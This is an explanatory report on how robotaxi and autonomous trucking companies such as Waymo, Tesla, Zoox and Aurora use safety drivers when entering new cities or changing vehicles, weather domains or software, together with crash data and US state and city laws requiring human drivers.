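Cities differ in road geometry, traffic rules and how road users interact, and software trained in one can fail in another, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026). Some differences are obvious immediately. Detroit has the "Michigan left", in which drivers who want to turn left go past the junction and make a U-turn further on. Many traffic lights in Texas are mounted horizontally. A test car meets such features many times a day, so the safety driver's takeovers should soon show whether the system can handle them.

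Local habits take longer to notice. In Pittsburgh, drivers waiting to turn left often go first when the light turns green, and oncoming drivers let them. A car that doesn't predict this may brake late or hold up traffic without breaking a law or hitting anything, so the problem won't appear in crash records. A safety driver who knows the city can report it.

Driving in one city can't reveal errors in the map of another. Cruise's map had a lane edge wrong on one San Francisco street, and driving in Phoenix would not have exposed the error. For finding such errors, the number of streets the test cars cover matters more than their total mileage.

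Responses to school buses and emergency vehicles are harder to test because cars meet these vehicles less often. State laws differ on when traffic must stop for a school bus on a divided road. School buses also run mainly at the start and end of the school day, so cars supervised only from June to August would meet hardly any. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* mentions a Waymo that drove past a stopped school bus in Atlanta, where the company was already offering driverless rides. Whatever supervised driving Waymo had done there had not prevented the error. A company can stage encounters with buses, fire engines and patrol cars on a closed course, which is quicker than waiting for them in traffic.

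### Waymo's entry sequence

Waymo (2023) described its first visits to new cities as "road trips". Specialists first manually drive a small fleet that is closed to the public, to give the system some context for where it is. The system then drives while the specialists watch, comment on the driving and flag local peculiarities. Meanwhile, engineers run the software in a virtual replica of the city to measure how well it generalises.

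Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says the company compares its cars' performance in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for local characteristics and refines the software where necessary. After the safety driver has left the car and employees have tried the service, Waymo admits the public from a waiting list before it opens the app to everyone. Waymo reported that it served nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas during the waiting-list stage, which lasted from February to August 2026.

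*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff, explains how the company decides that a car can operate without a safety driver. The review uses 12 criteria, from cybersecurity to the predicted rate of collisions. Approval applies to a particular vehicle and software release, operational design domain, set of locations and fleet size. Waymo's Safety Board can also limit the mileage in each city. For example, the domain may include rain of a certain strength everywhere, but the risk is less certain in a city that gets more of it, so the board can allow fewer miles there. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders don't know what results Waymo requires in a city.

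Waymo has gone back to using safety drivers even when expanding within one metropolitan area. By March 2022, it had been giving the public driverless rides in the eastern suburbs of Phoenix for over a year. When Waymo (2022) announced its expansion to downtown Phoenix, it still planned to begin with employees riding with a specialist in the driver's seat.

The table below gives the dates for five cities. Waymo's announcements are more precise about when the driver leaves than about when supervised driving began, so most entries in the second column give only the latest possible start. 9to5Google reported the first driverless runs near Phoenix, which probably had an employee in the back seat. In San Francisco, Waymo was testing at more than 100,000 miles a week (Waymo, 2021) seven months before it announced that it was ready to remove the safety driver (Waymo, 2022). The earliest public dates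 come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. The San Diego dates come from a photograph in Aere's *Driverless rideshare company Waymo to soon begin autonomous rides in San Diego* (2026) and from KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026).

| City | Testing with people at the wheel | First driverless driving | First public driverless rides | Time from driverless to public | Source |
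|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix area | Before October 2017 | Mid-October 2017 | 2020 | About three years | 9to5Google, IIHS |
| San Francisco | By August 2021 | March 2022 | 2022 | Under ten months | Waymo, IIHS |
| Miami | By November 2023 | November 2025 | By 15 April 2026 | Five months at most | Waymo, Waymo |
| Dallas | Unclear | Planned for weeks after Miami | 24 February 2026 | About three months | Waymo, Waymo |
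| San Diego | Car in the city by 16 January 2026 | After 8 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Under two months | Aere, KGTV |

The time between removing the driver and opening rides to the public has shrunk from about three years to under two months. The time with a person at the wheel may not have shrunk as much. In San Diego, Waymo had a car on the streets almost six months before Waymo (2026) announced that its specialists would soon leave. The company's plans also still include long gaps. CleanTechnica reported that Waymo's cars were about to appear in Toronto in 2026, with the first riders expected in 2028.

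Permits and company schedules also affect these dates. In January, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve a safety plan for its larger California territory, according to its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026). *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reports that the final approval for San Diego came in August, shortly before public rides began. But Denver and Tampa, which did not need California's approval, opened on the same day as San Diego, according to Fox Business' *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Three such different cities are unlikely to have become ready on the same day, so Waymo probably chose the date for company-wide reasons, such as the supply of its new vehicles.

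Las Vegas was not part of that launch, although Waymo had made its cars there driverless in July, according to Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*. *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reported that the driverless test phase in Detroit began in early October.

### How well does the system carry over?

Waymo (2022) wrote that lessons from one city gave it "a significant head start in every new location", and in 2025 the company said that it had fewer local differences to address with each new city. Both claims are plausible, but Waymo gave no count of those differences and no results from its virtual replicas.

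Waymo's crash records are better evidence. The company publishes the number of crashes per million driverless miles on surface streets, along with a human benchmark adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive. The table shows crashes in which anyone reported an injury, up to June 2026.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
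|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's own crash rate is a better measure of how well the system carries over to a new city than the percentage reduction, which also depends on how often people crash there. Of the two newest cities, Austin has a slightly lower rate than any of the older three, and Atlanta's rate falls within their range. But Atlanta's rate is based on only about seven crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. The upper end would be three times the Phoenix rate, though still far below the human benchmark.

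Serious injuries are too rare to show how safe a robotaxi is in a new city. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. But a driver no safer than the human average would have had a 15 per cent chance of having none. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page left Atlanta out of its comparison with human drivers because the company hadn't driven enough miles there.

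A supervised phase is even less likely to measure the rate of serious crashes directly. Waymo would need to drive about 13.6 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was below Atlanta's human benchmark. At 100,000 miles a week, its pace in San Francisco in 2021, that would take more than two and a half years. The phase is therefore much more useful for finding specific local faults.

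The IIHS study is a partly independent check, since its mileage data came from Waymo. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that someone would normally report to the police. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo began limited operation only in 2024, it was 4 per cent higher. The Austin sample was too small to be good evidence of a problem, but this means the independent evidence is weakest for the newest city.

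All these figures come from cars that Waymo had already tested locally, with specialists on board, and then confined to places it judged suitable. They show that the whole procedure works well, but not how the cars would have performed without the supervised phase.

Academic researchers have tested driving software in places absent from its training data, using public models much smaller than Waymo's. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) examined a standard benchmark built from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They found that 89.6 per cent of its test scenes lay within four metres of a training scene, so a model could score well by memorising the street. They then trained the same models with the test areas kept separate, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither version's training data.

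The benchmark scores planned paths out of 100 and penalises collisions, slow progress and leaving the road. Models that used sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when the training and test data did not overlap geographically, while a model with no sensors, which could not recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. In the worst case, the share of scenes that a model failed completely rose from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent. Scores fell mostly in places where the original training drives had passed. When the researchers removed Pittsburgh from the training data, two models lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities.

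Löwens and colleagues had earlier also left Pittsburgh out and found no drop, but their test partly re-rendered scenes from new viewpoints. The disagreement may come from this difference in tests. Poh and colleagues did not examine whether their result would hold if scenes were re-rendered.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) measured collisions instead. A model trained only in Boston had a collision rate of 0.01 per cent there, against 0.10 to 0.51 per cent in three districts of Singapore. The Boston figure may be too low, because the standard version of that dataset also has a large overlap between training and test locations. The fivefold difference within Singapore suggests that a single safety case for a whole city would be rather crude.

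Some of the adaptation can happen before any car arrives. Wang and colleagues tested a model trained on driving in Boston, and it reached its goal in 42 per cent of simulated scenes in Singapore. They then trained copies of the model together in a simulator built from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, without any recordings of local drivers. The success rate rose to over 90 per cent. The scenes lasted only nine seconds. The software also received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of having to detect them, so the test did not measure whether a car would misread a sign or overlook a pedestrian.

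These numbers don't apply directly to Waymo, because its cars carry lidar, radar and detailed maps, which supply much of the road layout that the research models had to remember. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company uses its maps to "jump-start" validation. Still, the research gives a good reason to test a system on streets it has not trained on, as a supervised phase in a new city does, at least in its first weeks.

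### Zoox and Tesla

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, so it puts its sensors and software into ordinary cars and tests those with a driver at the wheel. The converted cars can map a city and show whether the software can interpret local traffic signals and driving habits. They reveal less about how the robotaxi itself brakes and turns, or what its sensors can detect from their positions on the vehicle.

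The arrangement also limits what Zoox can do after an incident, because it cannot put a safety driver in its robotaxis. It would have to withdraw them and send out the converted cars. There is little evidence on how Zoox performs from city to city. IIHS counted ten Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024 that someone would probably have reported to the police, but could not calculate a crash rate because Zoox had not provided its mileage.

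Tesla let the public ride while its employees were still in the cars, whereas Waymo now removes the specialist before it opens rides to the public. In Austin, Tesla's full change took about 14 months from the first public rides in June 2025. Its monitors moved from the passenger seat to the driver's seat for highway trips before they left the cars. The first rides without a monitor came in January 2026, when only part of the fleet was driverless, and Bonk reported seven months later that the cars appeared to be running unsupervised.

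Tesla's fleet stayed small throughout. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had forecast 500 or more robotaxis in the Austin area by the end of 2025, but in June 2026 the company had 59 in three Texas cities, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). A small fleet limits the harm a hidden fault can do, but it also gathers evidence slowly. Waymo also uses fleet size to limit this harm.

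Tesla's practice outside Austin is harder to establish. Its Bay Area cars and Detroit Cybercabs had drivers, but the new city may not have been the reason. State law may have required drivers in the Bay Area, and the Cybercab was a new vehicle. Little public evidence shows who was on board when Tesla entered its second and third Texas cities.

### A needed check or a habit?

If starting with safety drivers again is a necessary check, we would expect the drivers to find local faults, the company to fix those faults before removing the drivers, and difficult cities to take longer. Waymo's account of its method fits these expectations, as does its decision to start with drivers again in downtown Phoenix. Favarò and colleagues also mention that a single event has blocked an entire deployment, although they don't describe the event or how the company found it.

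Legal requirements can't fully explain the practice. Until 2026, a company in Texas could run driverless cars without a state permit, yet Waymo says it takes a consistent approach in every new city.

Starting with drivers also seems to be partly habit. Waymo calls removing the driver "routine", and it opened three very different cities on the same day. It also writes that it wants to earn the trust of the places it enters, and a few months with people visibly at the wheel may help. The phase is fairly cheap, because someone has to drive the streets to map them anyway. After what happened to Cruise, a company could sensibly keep the drivers for a while even if it expected them to find almost no problems.

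Starting with drivers again probably still catches problems, but fewer in each additional American city. Mapping errors alone justify sending people to drive the streets. Months of supervised driving are harder to justify in a city that closely resembles those Waymo already serves. They should be easier to justify in London and Singapore, where Waymo plans to operate and traffic drives on the left.

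Waymo's 2026 post argues that driving without a person reveals new situations that humans "might unconsciously smooth over" during supervised testing. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* read the post as an attack on Tesla, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument. But the argument also applies to Waymo's own specialists. If one of them slows the car before a confusing junction, the company may never find out what the system would have done there.

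Intervention records could show which explanation is closer to the truth. A company would need to count takeovers in a new city from the first supervised mile and compare them with takeovers in an established city on the same software version. It would also have to simulate what the car would have done without each takeover, because drivers may be more nervous on unfamiliar streets. If the rate of necessary takeovers starts high and falls as the company fixes local faults, the supervised phase is useful. If the rate matches the established city's from the beginning, the drivers are mostly confirming what the company already knew.

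This comparison would not need a huge amount of driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an established city has one necessary takeover per 50,000 miles. Over 500,000 miles, a new city would have about 10 necessary takeovers if it were as easy to drive in as the established one, and 20 if it were twice as hard. A count of 16 or more would occur less than 5 per cent of the time in the first case and 84 per cent in the second. At Waymo's 2021 pace in San Francisco, driving 500,000 miles would take five weeks.

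The company could test this even more directly by keeping a copy of the software it arrived with. It could run that copy and the version it launched through simulations of the situations its cars met during the supervised phase. The difference would estimate how much the phase had improved the driving, although the company would have to separate out the effects of other software updates from the same months.

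Federal rules don't require companies to report their mileage or whether a person was supervising, as IIHS notes, so outsiders can't make these comparisons. Waymo probably has most of the data. In its readiness review, it predicts collision rates from real collisions, near misses, and simulations of what might otherwise have happened. It could publish those predictions for each new city at the start and end of supervised driving.

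## When does a new vehicle or new weather bring the driver back?

A company's evidence that its cars are safe without a driver can stop applying if it changes the vehicle or lets the cars drive in worse weather, even on streets where they have driven often. Waymo tested its new Ojai robotaxi with people at the wheel while its older Jaguars were carrying the public without a driver, and in 2026 it began testing a Hyundai the same way. Companies rarely bring the driver back for new software, although it can change how a car drives as much as a new vehicle or worse weather can.

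### How a change weakens the evidence

New sensors change the information the software receives. Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides* reports that the Ojai has 13 cameras, down from 29 on the Jaguar. It has four lidars and six radars, and its cameras are sharper, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time*. Fewer but better cameras may well be an improvement, but the blind spots are in different places, and software trained on the old images can misread the new ones.

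Old recordings also lose some of their value when the vehicle changes. Engineers often test software by replaying recorded drives, but a recording from a Jaguar doesn't show what an Ojai's cameras would have captured from a different height and angle. Engineers can re-render the scene from the new position, but the test's accuracy then depends on how accurate the rendering is.

A new vehicle brakes and turns differently from the old one because its weight, tyres and wheelbase are different. If the software is tuned for the old car's brakes, it may start braking too late in a heavier vehicle. The new vehicle also has its own backup steering and brakes, which can fail differently from the old ones. Engineers can measure much of this on a track.

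Bad weather affects both sensing and grip. Snow hides lane markings and kerbs, falling flakes reflect lidar beams, and spray from trucks coats the sensors. Once a car starts braking, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*) to stop, where *v* is its speed, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *μ* measures grip. With typical values of *μ* (in parentheses), a car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 43 feet on a dry road (0.7), 60 feet on a wet one (0.5), 150 feet on packed snow (0.2) and 300 feet on ice (0.1). On packed snow, when its sensors may be at their worst, the car therefore has to detect a pedestrian more than three times as far away as on a dry road, or drive much more slowly.

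### Which claims survive a change?

Engineers use change-impact analysis to work out how much of a safety case is still valid after a change. They list the claims in the case, trace each one to its evidence, and check whether that evidence depended on the part that changed. A claim still holds if its evidence didn't depend on that part. Otherwise it needs new tests, and where a track or simulation can't reproduce the conditions well enough, it needs miles on public roads with a safety driver.

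The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for its testing rules partly addresses new vehicles by requiring the safety case to cover how the company fitted its system to the vehicle. This can include changes to the base vehicle, their effect on its safety features, and how the company tested new hardware and software together.

The table shows possible results of the analysis for five kinds of change. The entries are reasonable engineering expectations and do not come from any company's safety case.

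| Change | Claims that mostly survive | What needs new tests | What supervised miles could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sensors | Traffic rules, predictions of how people behave | Detection range, blind spots, loss of one sensor | Unusual objects and lighting that nobody thought to stage |
| New body | Traffic rules, predictions, much of the object recognition | Braking, turning, backup systems, sensor positions | Hills, potholes, tight kerbs |
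| Rain, fog or wind | Driving in clear weather | Detection through spray and fog, stability in gusts | Dense traffic in a real storm |
| Snow | Driving in clear weather | Grip, sensor cleaning | Hidden lanes, snow banks, local winter driving habits |
| Routine software update | Claims about the vehicle's hardware | Replays of recorded drives, simulations, past incidents | Usually little |

The result matters because the old evidence can easily outweigh the new. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles by February 2026. If each counted as 1 per cent of a mile in a new vehicle, together they would count as 2 million miles, 80 times the 25,000 test miles that California now requires when a company adds a vehicle model to its permit.

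The case for a new vehicle therefore depends heavily on how much weight to give the miles driven in the old one, which is an engineering judgement. The weight also differs by claim. It may be close to 100 per cent for predicting what pedestrians do at a crossing, but close to zero for how far away a new camera can detect them.

### From the Jaguar to the Ojai

When Waymo presented its sixth-generation driving system, which the Ojai uses, it argued that experience from earlier hardware "drastically reduces the miles needed" to train and validate the new system (Waymo, 2024). By August 2024, the new sensors had covered thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation. Waymo expected to remove the safety driver "in about half the time", presumably compared with the previous generation. EVMagz later described footage of road tests with a safety driver still on board.

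The California DMV approved the Ojai for deployment on 21 November 2025, along with a larger service area. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), its application to the California Public Utilities Commission, gives a single operational design domain for the Ojai and the Jaguar, with the same road types, speeds, hours and weather. The DMV had therefore accepted that the Ojai could drive wherever and whenever the Jaguar could. The letter doesn't explain what evidence persuaded the department, but it covers matters such as the vehicle's appearance, the in-car screens and a way for riders to sound the horn to find their car.

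Waymo began driverless operation with its sixth-generation system on 12 February 2026, according to eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* (2026), 18 months after presenting it. APH Networks' *Waymo Begins Fully Autonomous Operations With 6th-Generation Tech* reports that the first riders were employees in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

Members of the public followed in May. Transport Topics reported that their first rides would be free so that Waymo could gather feedback, but Waymo could not yet charge for them in California. The fleet grew from just over 100 Ojais in May to more than 300 by early August, according to New Mobility News' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026).

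The California Public Utilities Commission approved paid rides on 14 August, more than six months after Waymo applied. During its review, it asked Waymo for more information on how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders during major disruptions, but it did not check the driving a second time. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks, and said this had happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Commission staff ruled that the objection fell outside their review and that road safety was a matter for the DMV.

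Waymo thus introduced the Ojai in stages, but little is public about the supervised stage, including how many miles it covered and how often the drivers took over. The most direct test of whether the safety evidence from the Jaguar applies to the Ojai would be to compare the two vehicles' separate crash rates in the same cities over the same months.

The Hyundai IONIQ 5 may show more clearly what a new vehicle body requires, because it uses the same sixth-generation system as the Ojai. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it had begun driving the Hyundai autonomously with a specialist present, to validate the system for driverless operation. In the same post, Waymo announced driverless operation in four new cities. If Waymo removes the specialists from the Hyundai much sooner than it did from the Ojai, most of the earlier work on the Ojai was probably on the sensors and software.

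### Rain, wind and snow

Aurora's first driverless truck drove only by day and in dry weather. Aurora told shareholders in February 2026 that bad weather had constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40 per cent of the time in 2025. By then it had validated driverless operation in rain, fog and heavy wind with a new software release. It also planned to haul sand in west Texas for more than 20 hours a day, which means driving at night. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness is a smaller problem for it than fog, but cameras need headlights or street lighting.

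The 40 per cent figure measures lost working time, not risk. Aurora's letter doesn't give the rainfall, wind speeds or visibility in the company's tests, or the miles driven in each condition. The trucks still had observers in the driver's seat at Paccar's request, so a person was probably aboard for the first driverless trips in rain.

Aurora credited its progress in bad weather to software, but it put drivers in its trucks to open new routes. In the same month, it started supervised runs between Dallas and Laredo, aiming to validate the route for driverless operation by the end of March. It had cut its driverless fleet from the 10 trucks it had in December, partly to free up trucks for this kind of work. It was also trying out its next set of hardware on a test track.

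Waymo's operating domain in California includes all rain and fog, but the company does not allow driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. A driverless car that encounters these conditions is designed to stop safely. In a supervised car, the system also alerts the driver, who can take over and finish the trip. After heavy snow, Waymo must therefore either use drivers or keep its cars off the affected roads.

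The sixth-generation system is meant to loosen that limit. Waymo (2026) said the system would let it expand into places with "extreme winter weather", and InsideEVs reported that Waymo planned to enter markets with regular snow for the first time that year. Its driverless cars reached Denver and Detroit only in the second half of 2026, so by early December they had operated in a few weeks of winter at most.

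Supervised driving in earlier winters could have filled the gap, but it is unclear how many miles Waymo's specialists supervised on snow-covered roads, or how often they took over. The number of separate snowfalls matters more than the mileage, because every car out on the same day meets similar conditions. If a city's fleet drove on 15 snowy days in a winter without a serious failure, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that serious failures happen on fewer than about 18 per cent of snowy days. Waymo would therefore need several winters, several cities or a lot of track testing to show that it can handle snow.

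### How many miles does California require?

The final 2026 rules require cars and other light vehicles to complete at least 50,000 test miles for a first permit and 25,000 for a later change. Low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles in every case. The California DMV proposed the 25,000-mile figure for deployment permits in April 2025.

| Application | Light vehicles | Heavy trucks | Must a safety driver be at the wheel? |
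|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless testing permit | 50,000 | 500,000 | Yes |
| Change to a driverless testing permit | 25,000 | 250,000 | Yes |
| First permit for driverless deployment | 50,000 | 500,000 supervised and 500,000 under the driverless testing permit | Only for the trucks' supervised miles |
| Change to a deployment permit | 25,000 | 250,000 | No, miles under either testing permit count |

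Truck companies can drive up to four-fifths of each total outside California if they give the DMV the same reports on that driving. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for its deployment rules, like the one for testing, requires a company to apply before it does any of the following:

- change the system's level of automation;
- use a new type of road;
- raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour;
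- enter a new area;
- lift a restriction, such as one on driving in snow;
- add a make or model of vehicle;
- change the permitted days or hours.

In practice, a new model's first 25,000 test miles in California have a person at the wheel, because a company must complete that many supervised miles before it can add the model to its driverless testing permit and drive it with no one at the wheel. A company changing its deployment permit can count driverless miles toward the required total. The DMV approved the Ojai five months before adopting these thresholds, so they did not apply to it.

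A large company could easily meet a 25,000-mile requirement. At the pace of Waymo's San Francisco testing in 2021, it would take less than two days. Driving that far without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the cars fail no more than about once every 8,300 miles on average. That distance is enough to expose a serious mistake in fitting the system to a new vehicle, but not a rare fault.

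The rule is weaker still for weather. The miles must cover the intended domain, but the rule for light vehicles doesn't specify how many must be driven in snow. A company could meet the total mostly on dry roads. The DMV would have to notice this when it reviews the updated safety case, which can use simulation as well as road data. The department can ask for more information and refuse the change if it isn't satisfied.

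### Why does new software rarely bring the driver back?

California's list includes neither software updates nor new sensors on a model that already has approval. But new software can change how a vehicle drives more than a new body does. In its February letter, Aurora describes a new vision architecture that lets its trucks perceive their surroundings with less computing power. If replacing a truck's cameras would call for supervised driving, replacing the software that interprets their images arguably should too.

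The usual defence of updating software without bringing drivers back is that software is easier to test and undo than a change of vehicle. When the sensors stay the same, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded drives and examine every difference. They can install the update in a few cars first and restore the old version if something goes wrong. Waymo's readiness review also covers the software release, so an update can get a formal check without a person in the car.

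Companies also need to update their systems quickly, and putting drivers back for each update would delay repairs. California requires companies to certify that they will update their systems as necessary to improve safety, and its DMV describes the safety case as a document that companies must refine throughout the system's life.

Testing a new version on recorded drives works well for small updates but less well for large ones. Recordings contain only situations the fleet has already met, and the other road users in a recording can't react when the new version drives differently. Waymo's repair for freeway construction zones in the summer of 2026 was largely a software change, and by November its cars were driving into a closure again.

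A better trigger would be a large enough change in how the vehicle drives, whether the cause is hardware or software. A company could count how often the old and new versions choose clearly different paths on the same recorded drives, and bring drivers back if the count passes a limit set in advance. A small correction would probably stay below the limit, while a new perception system might exceed it.

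The DMV may hear less about such changes than it first planned. Its April 2025 draft would have required companies with deployment permits to send it any material change to their safety case within 10 business days. In the final rules, that paragraph requires a company to submit its safety case only when it applies to change its permit. The department can still penalise a company that fails to report changes to the information in its application, but the rules don't specify whether a major software release counts as such a change.

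## Where does the law require a human driver from new entrants?

Some places require a person at the wheel of every automated car, regardless of how well the company's cars have driven elsewhere. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, but the eight cars it was running in New York City each had a specialist in the driver's seat. At the end of March, Waymo lost permission to run cars there even with specialists at the wheel.

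### How a law keeps the driver in the car

Washington, DC allows an automated vehicle on public roads only if a driver sits in the control seat, prepared to take over at any moment. The requirement comes from a 2013 law, *Autonomous vehicles permitted*, in the D.C. Code.

New York also effectively requires a human driver, through an ordinary traffic rule. The New York State Senate's *Control of steering mechanism* forbids anyone to operate a moving motor vehicle without at least one hand on the steering mechanism. This rules out both an empty car and one where a specialist watches the road without holding the wheel.

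Even supervised driving therefore needs an exception in New York, and a 2017 law provides one by letting the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approve tests. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller lists the conditions, which include a trained, licensed driver who stays in the driver's seat ready to take control. An earlier version of the law also put the tests under State Police supervision, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Authorization*. California lets companies progress from supervised testing to driverless service through a series of permits, but New York has no permit beyond supervised testing, so a company still needs the driver even after meeting every condition for years.

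A law that allows driverless testing can still have the effect of a ban if companies cannot yet apply for the permit. A second law in Washington, the D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Program*, provides for a permit that would let a company test with only a remote operator after it had tested with a person on board. Under one subsection, companies may test only with an operator in the vehicle until the city's transport department (DDOT) opens applications. The published text contains temporary amendments that were due to expire in January 2025, so the wording may have changed. The department still relies on the same subsection in *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) in the District*, which tells companies that all testing must have an operator behind the wheel.

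The law firm JGL Law wrote that the department had seemed for years to be trying to sabotage driverless cars. The department may instead have been waiting for the council to decide what it wanted. The department's April 2026 research report on automated vehicle policy made no recommendations.

Cities can also try to require a driver. In 2025, Boston councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a human safety operator in every automated vehicle and a study of the technology's effects on the city. It is unclear whether the council has voted on it.

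### What passed, failed or lapsed in 2026

In January, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, tried to add the missing step after supervised testing. New York State's memorandum on her budget bill describes a paid driverless pilot outside New York City and an extension of supervised testing to April 2028. The pilot would have started a year after the bill became law and ended in April 2028. Because the budget did not pass until late May, the pilot would have lasted about ten months. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that companies would have had to pay $1 million to take part.

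Hochul withdrew the pilot in February. Her spokesperson said "the support was not there", according to 6sqft's *Hochul nixes robotaxis outside NYC*. The budget the legislature passed on 26 May, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 10008* (2026), kept only the extension of testing. Smith Moses' *Set 2026-27 State Budget* lists the bill as signed.

Waymo's state and city testing permits expired on 31 March. THE CITY's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026) reported that people could still drive the cars manually to collect data. In September, Jefferson reported that no company had approval for driverless service anywhere in the state.

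Washington came closer to changing its law. Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, introduced a bill in May that would have created permits for driverless testing and commercial service. The committee heard more than 80 witnesses in a ten-hour hearing in July. Allen then produced a more cautious version, which Rogers (2026), in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, compared with the original:

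- Each company could run at most 200 vehicles, with 800 allowed across the city, and only new legislation could raise the cap.
- A company would need at least 90 days and 75,000 miles of driverless testing in the District before applying to run a commercial service.
- If the transport department missed its deadline for deciding on an application, the application would count as approved.
- The fee per mile fell from 15 cents to 7.5 cents, and the application fee from $1 million to $15,000.

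*Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reported that the committee voted the bill down on 12 November, three days after the date on the new version. Even if the bill had passed, Rogers did not expect paid rides before 2028, because the city would first have had to fund the programme, get through a congressional review and write the application forms.

Massachusetts's testing policy, which dates from a 2016 executive order, requires a person on board who can take over. Governor Maura Healey's office had planned to legalise driverless ride services through an economic development bill, the Mass Wins Act, but dropped the provision in the spring after meeting union leaders, before it reached a vote (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the Boston Globe).

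California had excluded heavy trucks from its automated vehicle programme, but in April it approved rules that allow them, starting with a safety driver on board (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

The table also lists three other New York bills, two of them from the legislative tracker BillTrack50: *NY S00344* (2025) and an entry on heavy vehicles (2025).

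| Place | Measure | Last reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | Supervised testing until April 2028 | Signed into law | Smith Moses |
| New York State | Paid driverless pilot outside New York City | Withdrawn, February 2026 | Jefferson |
| New York State | Driverless operation for insured vehicles that meet set conditions | In committee, January 2026 | BillTrack50 |
| New York State | Ban on robotaxis | Introduced | Jefferson |
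| New York State | A licensed person in every automated vehicle over 10,001 pounds | In committee, May 2025 | BillTrack50 |
| New York City | Waymo's supervised testing | Permits lapsed, 31 March 2026 | THE CITY |
| Washington, DC | Driverless testing and commercial permits | Failed in committee, 12 November 2026 | Bash |
| Massachusetts | Legal driverless ride services | Dropped, spring 2026 | Wilkins |
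| California | Testing and deployment of heavy automated trucks | Adopted, 28 April 2026 | Fredly |

### Who can overrule a city or a state?

A city can require a human driver only if state law does not pre-empt it. Pre-emption means that a higher level of government reserves a subject for itself, so lower levels cannot add rules. Texas did this in its 2017 law, so Austin could not have required Tesla or Waymo to keep someone at the wheel, regardless of the city's complaints about their cars.

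New York State gives New York City more power. Waymo needed approval from the city's transport department as well as the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, so the city could keep Waymo's automated cars off its streets even after the state renewed its testing law. Hochul's pilot would have operated in other cities, such as Buffalo and Albany, only if they opted in.

Congress could override both levels, but this is complicated because the federal government usually regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, while states license drivers and write traffic law. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed in 2017 and the Senate did not, would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles but left them in charge of licensing and traffic. A state could have argued that requiring a human driver was a licensing or traffic rule. Robert Latta, the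 Ohio Republican behind that bill, proposed a new version in early 2026.

The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a trucking bill that California Republican Vince Fong introduced in 2025, addresses the driver requirement more directly. It would let highly automated trucks run between states with nobody on board. This would matter most to a company like Aurora, whose routes cross state lines, and would do little for a robotaxi company waiting to enter Boston.

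### London and Tokyo

Waymo's plans for London and Tokyo bring it under national laws that already provide for driverless service, which New York and Washington lack.

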